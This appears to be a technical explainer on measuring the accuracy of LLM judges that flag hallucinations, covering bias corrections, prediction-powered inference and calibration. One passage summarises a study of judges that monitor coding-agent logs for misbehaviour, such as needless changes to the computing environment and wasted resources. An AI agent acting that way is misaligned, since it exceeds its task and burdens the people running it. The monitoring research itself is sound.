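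| Labels used to score the judge | F1 without examples | F1 with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| all the differing labels of selected annotators | 0.680 | 0.682 |
| randomly chosen labels from dissenting annotators | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| random flips | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| a language model's labels | not reported | 0.929 |

Random mistakes lowered the scores most because they often affected easy answers that the judge had got right. The annotators' mistakes lowered them less because the judge often made the same ones. A score can therefore look almost normal even when many labels are wrong.

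Using a language model's labels as the yardstick was far more misleading. Those labels were only 74.9% accurate, the same as the judge without examples, which had probably produced them. The judge with examples was almost the same system, so its F1 of 0.929 against those labels mostly measures the system's consistency with itself. A provenance team could make the same mistake by having a judge label its test set and then using those labels to test a slightly revised prompt.

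When Chen and colleagues also put the wrong labels into the training data, F1 for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The results show no clear difference between human mistakes and random flips, although the paper's introduction describes realistic noise as especially harmful. Flawed examples barely affected the prompted judge, whose F1 stayed between 0.685 and 0.692. This is only weak evidence that FaithJudge would tolerate flawed examples, because correct examples hadn't helped the TRIVIA+ judge either, and a judge that benefits from its examples may be affected more when they are wrong.

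### Long reference texts

The plain judge had the highest F1 of the six detectors that Chen and colleagues compared on TRIVIA+. Its recall was 82% and its precision 60%, so four in ten of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was 0.712 for reference texts under 1,000 characters, 0.722 for those from 1,000 to 5,000, and 0.621 for longer ones, where the other detectors scored between 0.504 and 0.594.

The plain judge's lower F1 on long texts may have little to do with length, although Chen and colleagues conclude that all the detectors deteriorate sharply on them. Errors appeared in 27.8% of the answers based on long texts, compared with 40.0% for short ones, and F1 falls when errors are rarer. A judge with 82% recall and a 29% false-positive rate at every length would have an F1 of about 0.73 on the short texts and 0.64 on the long ones, which is close to the drop Chen and colleagues observed.

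The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504, more than the change in error rate alone can explain. The long group also combines texts of just over 5,000 characters with the longest in the dataset, so these averages can't show how the plain judge handles the longest tool results.

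## Correcting a judge's count with a human-labelled sample

A team that runs a judge over thousands of replies often wants to know what share of them contain an error. The share the judge flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false positives and leaves out errors the judge missed. If people have labelled a sample of the replies, the team can correct for both. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so any mistakes in them carry over into the result.

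### The standard correction

Suppose a share π of the items contain an error and the judge flags a share p of all items. Its flags come from two groups, the errors it catches and the clean items it wrongly flags:

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

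Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. They treat correct responses as the positive class, whereas here the positive class is items with an error.

The Trajel judge flagged 141 of 153 hallucinated traces and passed 35 of 71 clean ones, so its sensitivity is 0.922 and its specificity 0.493. If it flags 60% of a new batch, the estimate is about 22%:

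π = (0.600 + 0.493 − 1) ÷ (0.922 + 0.493 − 1) = 0.093 ÷ 0.415 ≈ 0.22

In a batch of 1,000 traces, about 224 would then contain a hallucination. The judge would flag 207 of these, along with 393 of the 776 clean traces.

The raw share is too high when the true share is below the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates, and too low when it is above. That threshold is 87% for the Trajel judge and 33% for the invented judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If only a small share of entities is ungrounded, both judges' raw counts will overstate the problem.

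### How uncertain the estimate is

The 22% estimate depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate, which was measured on only 71 clean traces and has a 95% interval from about 39% to 62%. If the true rate were 39%, flagging 60% of traces would imply that 39% of them contained a hallucination. If it were 62%, the formula would give a negative share, because the judge would flag more than 60% of traces even if none contained a hallucination.

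Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in all three measured rates. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance is:

Var(π) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)²

Here n is the number of items in the new batch, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and erroneous items people have labelled. For the Trajel example, the adjusted 95% interval runs from 0% to 43%, even with an unlimited new batch. About 99% of the variance comes from the 71 clean traces, so running the judge on more traces would hardly help.

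The denominator is Youden's J. The Trajel judge has a J of 0.41, so the correction magnifies any error in the numerator 2.4 times. With a J of 0.85, it would magnify the error only 1.2 times.

Labelling the new batch directly would have been a better use of the reviewers' time. If they had labelled 224 random traces from it and found hallucinations in 22%, the interval would have been about 17% to 28%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than direct labelling with the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the items contain an error, and about 93% when a tenth do. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

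### Error rates from another model or task

The formula still works if errors become rarer or more common, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A different model or task can change both. The published scores for Trajel's six model configurations show how much this matters. The table applies the pooled error rates to each configuration:

| Configuration | Judge flagged | Corrected estimate | Reviewers found | Clean traces flagged |
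|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_6 | 64% | 33% | 52% | 6 of 20 |
| Model_12 | 76% | 61% | 71% | 5 of 12 |
| Model_7 | 76% | 60% | 68% | 7 of 13 |
| Model_17 | 83% | 79% | 81% | 4 of 8 |
| Model_19 | 88% | 90% | 64% | 11 of 15 |
| Model_16 | 100% | over 100% | 80% | 3 of 3 |

The correction didn't bring any of the six figures noticeably closer to what the reviewers found, and it made several worse. Model_6 and Model_19 were 12 points apart by the reviewers' count, 24 by the raw flags and 57 by the corrected estimates. Some of the spread in false-positive rates is probably chance, since each configuration had between 3 and 20 clean traces. But a team with so few clean traces can't tell chance from a real difference, and either one makes the correction inaccurate.

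Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two small models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer ruled out a Gemma lead, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

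In mathematics, the judge's J differed less between the models, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, although the two models were almost tied. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models as warning signs, not as proof that a correction is valid. He recommends reporting both with confidence intervals and stating whether the models share one set of error rates.

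### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Instead of borrowing error rates, a team can have people label a random sample of the new batch and measure how far the judge's total is off there. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For a simple share, the estimate is:

π = share flagged in the whole batch − (share flagged in the sample − share with errors in the sample)

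The part in brackets is called the rectifier. Suppose a judge about as accurate as Trajel's flags 60% of 10,000 traces. People label 200 of them and find a hallucination in 47 (23.5%). The judge flagged 124 of the same 200 (62%). Its rate was 38.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the batch is 60 − 38.5 = 21.5%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions don't make the result invalid and merely fail to make it more precise. With the original formula, they can make it less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, the estimate has a margin of 7.4 points, compared with 5.9 if the team ignored the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the judge counts:

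π = share with errors in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the whole batch − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is roughly π(1 − π)J ÷ [p(1 − p)], so a weak judge gets little weight. The table also includes a second invented case, in which a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 13% of 10,000 entities. People label 200 of these entities and find 20 ungrounded, while the judge flagged 27 of the same 200.

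| Method | Judge like Trajel's | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 23.5% ± 5.9 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Original method | 21.5% ± 7.4 | 9.5% ± 3.3 |
| PPI++ | 22.9% ± 5.5 | 9.7% ± 2.8 |

With PPI++, the weak judge is worth about 25 extra human labels and the accurate one about 240.

These methods need labels from the batch in question or one just like it. In Trajel, the judge flagged 79.0% of traces and the reviewers 68.3%, so the rectifier was 10.7 points. Subtracting that from the 60% in the new batch would give 49%, whereas the standard correction gives 22%. When Lee, Zeng and colleagues changed only the true rate in a simulation, the original method became biased but the standard correction did not.

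Fresh human labels don't always correct the estimates from a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### Which items people should label

The simplest sample to label is a random one from the whole batch, including items the judge passed, because people need to check those too to find errors it missed. The sample should leave out any items the developers used to improve the prompt, since the judge will probably do better on those than on the rest.

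When errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them. A team can instead label 100 random flags and 100 random passes, then weight each group by its size:

π = share flagged × share of flags that are right + share passed × share of passes that are wrong

For the more accurate judge, this would give an estimate of about 9.7% with a margin of 2.2 points, the smallest margin of any method here. The margin is approximate because the 100 passes would contain only about one missed entity.

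The margin of error of the standard correction depends on how the labelled sample is split between clean and erroneous items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how to split the rest. In the Trajel example, the best split under the variance formula is about six clean traces for each hallucinated one, or 194 clean and 30 hallucinated. Trajel had 71 clean and 153 hallucinated, and the better split would have cut the margin from about 22 points to 14.

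People can't tell an item's class until they have labelled it, so a team that wants a given split between classes may have to label more items than it uses. Planting errors avoids this, but the judge's recall on planted errors may differ from its recall on natural ones.

### Kappa when errors are rare

A small random sample also makes kappa hard to interpret. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges on the logs of coding agents. Three annotators labelled 200 runs for four kinds of misbehaviour, including reading the wrong files, making needless changes to the computing environment and wasting resources. Two of the four were rare, as ungrounded entities often are, though none is a provenance error.

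| Judge | Misbehaviour | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | reading the wrong files | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | changing the environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | changing the environment | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | wasting resources | 48.0% | 0.01 |

Suppose the annotators flagged two of the 200 runs for changing the environment and Claude flagged two different runs. They would agree on 196 runs, or 98%. But two raters who each flag 1% of runs at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero.

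Do and colleagues attribute most of the low kappas to this effect. But with 98% agreement on 200 runs and violations this rare, kappa can be −0.01 only if Claude and the annotators never flagged the same run. One shared flag, with the same four disagreements, would have raised it to about 0.32. Kappa therefore correctly shows that Claude found none of the violations that people found, which can't be seen from the 98% agreement. The sample is too small to show whether Claude would usually miss violations. If there were two and it missed both, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 0% to about 66%.

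As a judge, DeepSeek agreed with people on only 48% of runs. If few runs wasted resources, it must have wrongly flagged about half of all runs, so the rarity of wasteful runs doesn't explain its result. A team should therefore publish the counts behind its kappa and label enough ungrounded entities to measure recall directly.

Do and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect that judges track an agent's total resource use less reliably as the log grows, but they don't report error rates by length. If length affects error rates, those measured on short conversations will give the wrong correction for long ones. A team can check this by measuring error rates separately for short and long conversations.

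### When the judge and the agents share a model

A judge's error rates may also depend on which model wrote the answer. A judge with self-preference tends to rate output from its own model, or a closely related one, too favourably. A provenance judge with this bias would miss more ungrounded entities in that output.

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, studied a system in which one agent writes an answer and two others revise it in turn. All three agents and the judge ran on Llama 3.1. In an August 2026 revision of the May study, they rescored the same 930 outputs with judges from other model families.

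Of the 310 prompts, 93 concerned invented claims, such as a World Health Organization trial that never took place. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured how clearly an answer said that the subject was unreal, unverified or uncertain. That score is closer to a measure of factual correctness than of provenance. The user's message names the invented trial, so a provenance judge should treat the name as grounded.

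Three people labelled the final answers to these 93 prompts on a five-point scale, from refuting the claim to treating it as real. By majority vote, 10 answers presented the invented item as real and 27 didn't address whether it was real. The labellers' agreement beyond chance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.586, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

The new prompt gave the judge one answer at a time, without revealing which agent wrote it or whether high scores were good. Gosmar and Dahl also ran it on the original Llama model, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of the model:

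| Judge | Rank correlation with human labels | Mean score for answers that didn't address the claim | Change from first to final answer, all 310 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original prompt | 0.477 | 0.740 | +0.203 |
| Llama 3.1, new prompt | 0.599 | 0.630 | −0.028 |
| Qwen 3, new prompt | 0.627 | 0.074 | +0.002 |
| Gemma 4, new prompt | 0.772 | 0.179 | +0.005 |

(The correlations have their signs reversed, so that higher means closer to the human labels.)

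The improvement on invented claims also appeared with the new judges, but it was smaller. Between the first and final answers, the score rose by 0.378 with the original judge, 0.274 with Gemma and 0.200 with Qwen. On the 217 realistic prompts, the score rose by 0.128 with the original judge but fell by 0.111 with Gemma and 0.082 with Qwen.

The judge's original prompt is more likely than self-preference to explain the gain that disappeared over all 310 prompts, because the gain also disappeared when the same Llama model used the new prompt. The original prompt presented all three answers together, labelled by stage, and the judge's system instructions described what each stage should score on a related measure.

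The study can't rule out self-preference either. Llama 3.1 wrote every answer, so if the Llama judge raised all their scores by the same amount, the change from first to final answer would stay the same. Llama's high scores for answers that didn't address the claim could reflect self-preference or a weaker ability to distinguish ignoring a claim from refuting it. A direct test would give each judge human-labelled answers from several model families and compare its error rates across families. The standard correction also requires those rates whenever a team uses one judge to compare several models.

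### What "90% sure" means

The methods above estimate how many items in a batch contain an error, but not how likely a particular verdict, such as one on King Street, is to be right. A judge's stated confidence could help with that if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts the judge gives with 90% confidence are right.

To measure calibration, a team groups the judge's verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group with human labels. If 100 verdicts have a stated confidence of 90% and the human labels agree with 72 of them, the judge is overconfident by 18 percentage points at that level.

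None of the judge studies in this section made this measurement. Badave and colleagues asked their judge for true or false, and Do and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts. The scores in Gosmar and Dahl's study run from 0 to 1, but they describe the answer, not the chance that the judge is right. So these studies don't support reading a judge's "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right.

Confidence calibrated on one batch can also be wrong on the next. The more accurate judge's precision drops from 67% to 15% when the share of ungrounded entities falls from 10% to 1%, so if it had been calibrated to give its flags 67% confidence, it would be far too confident at the lower share.

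Prediction-powered inference can use the judge's stated confidence without assuming that it is calibrated. The judge's stated probability that an entity is ungrounded replaces its yes-or-no verdict, and the human-labelled sample corrects the average error. This can make the estimate more precise if entities with higher stated probabilities are ungrounded more often.
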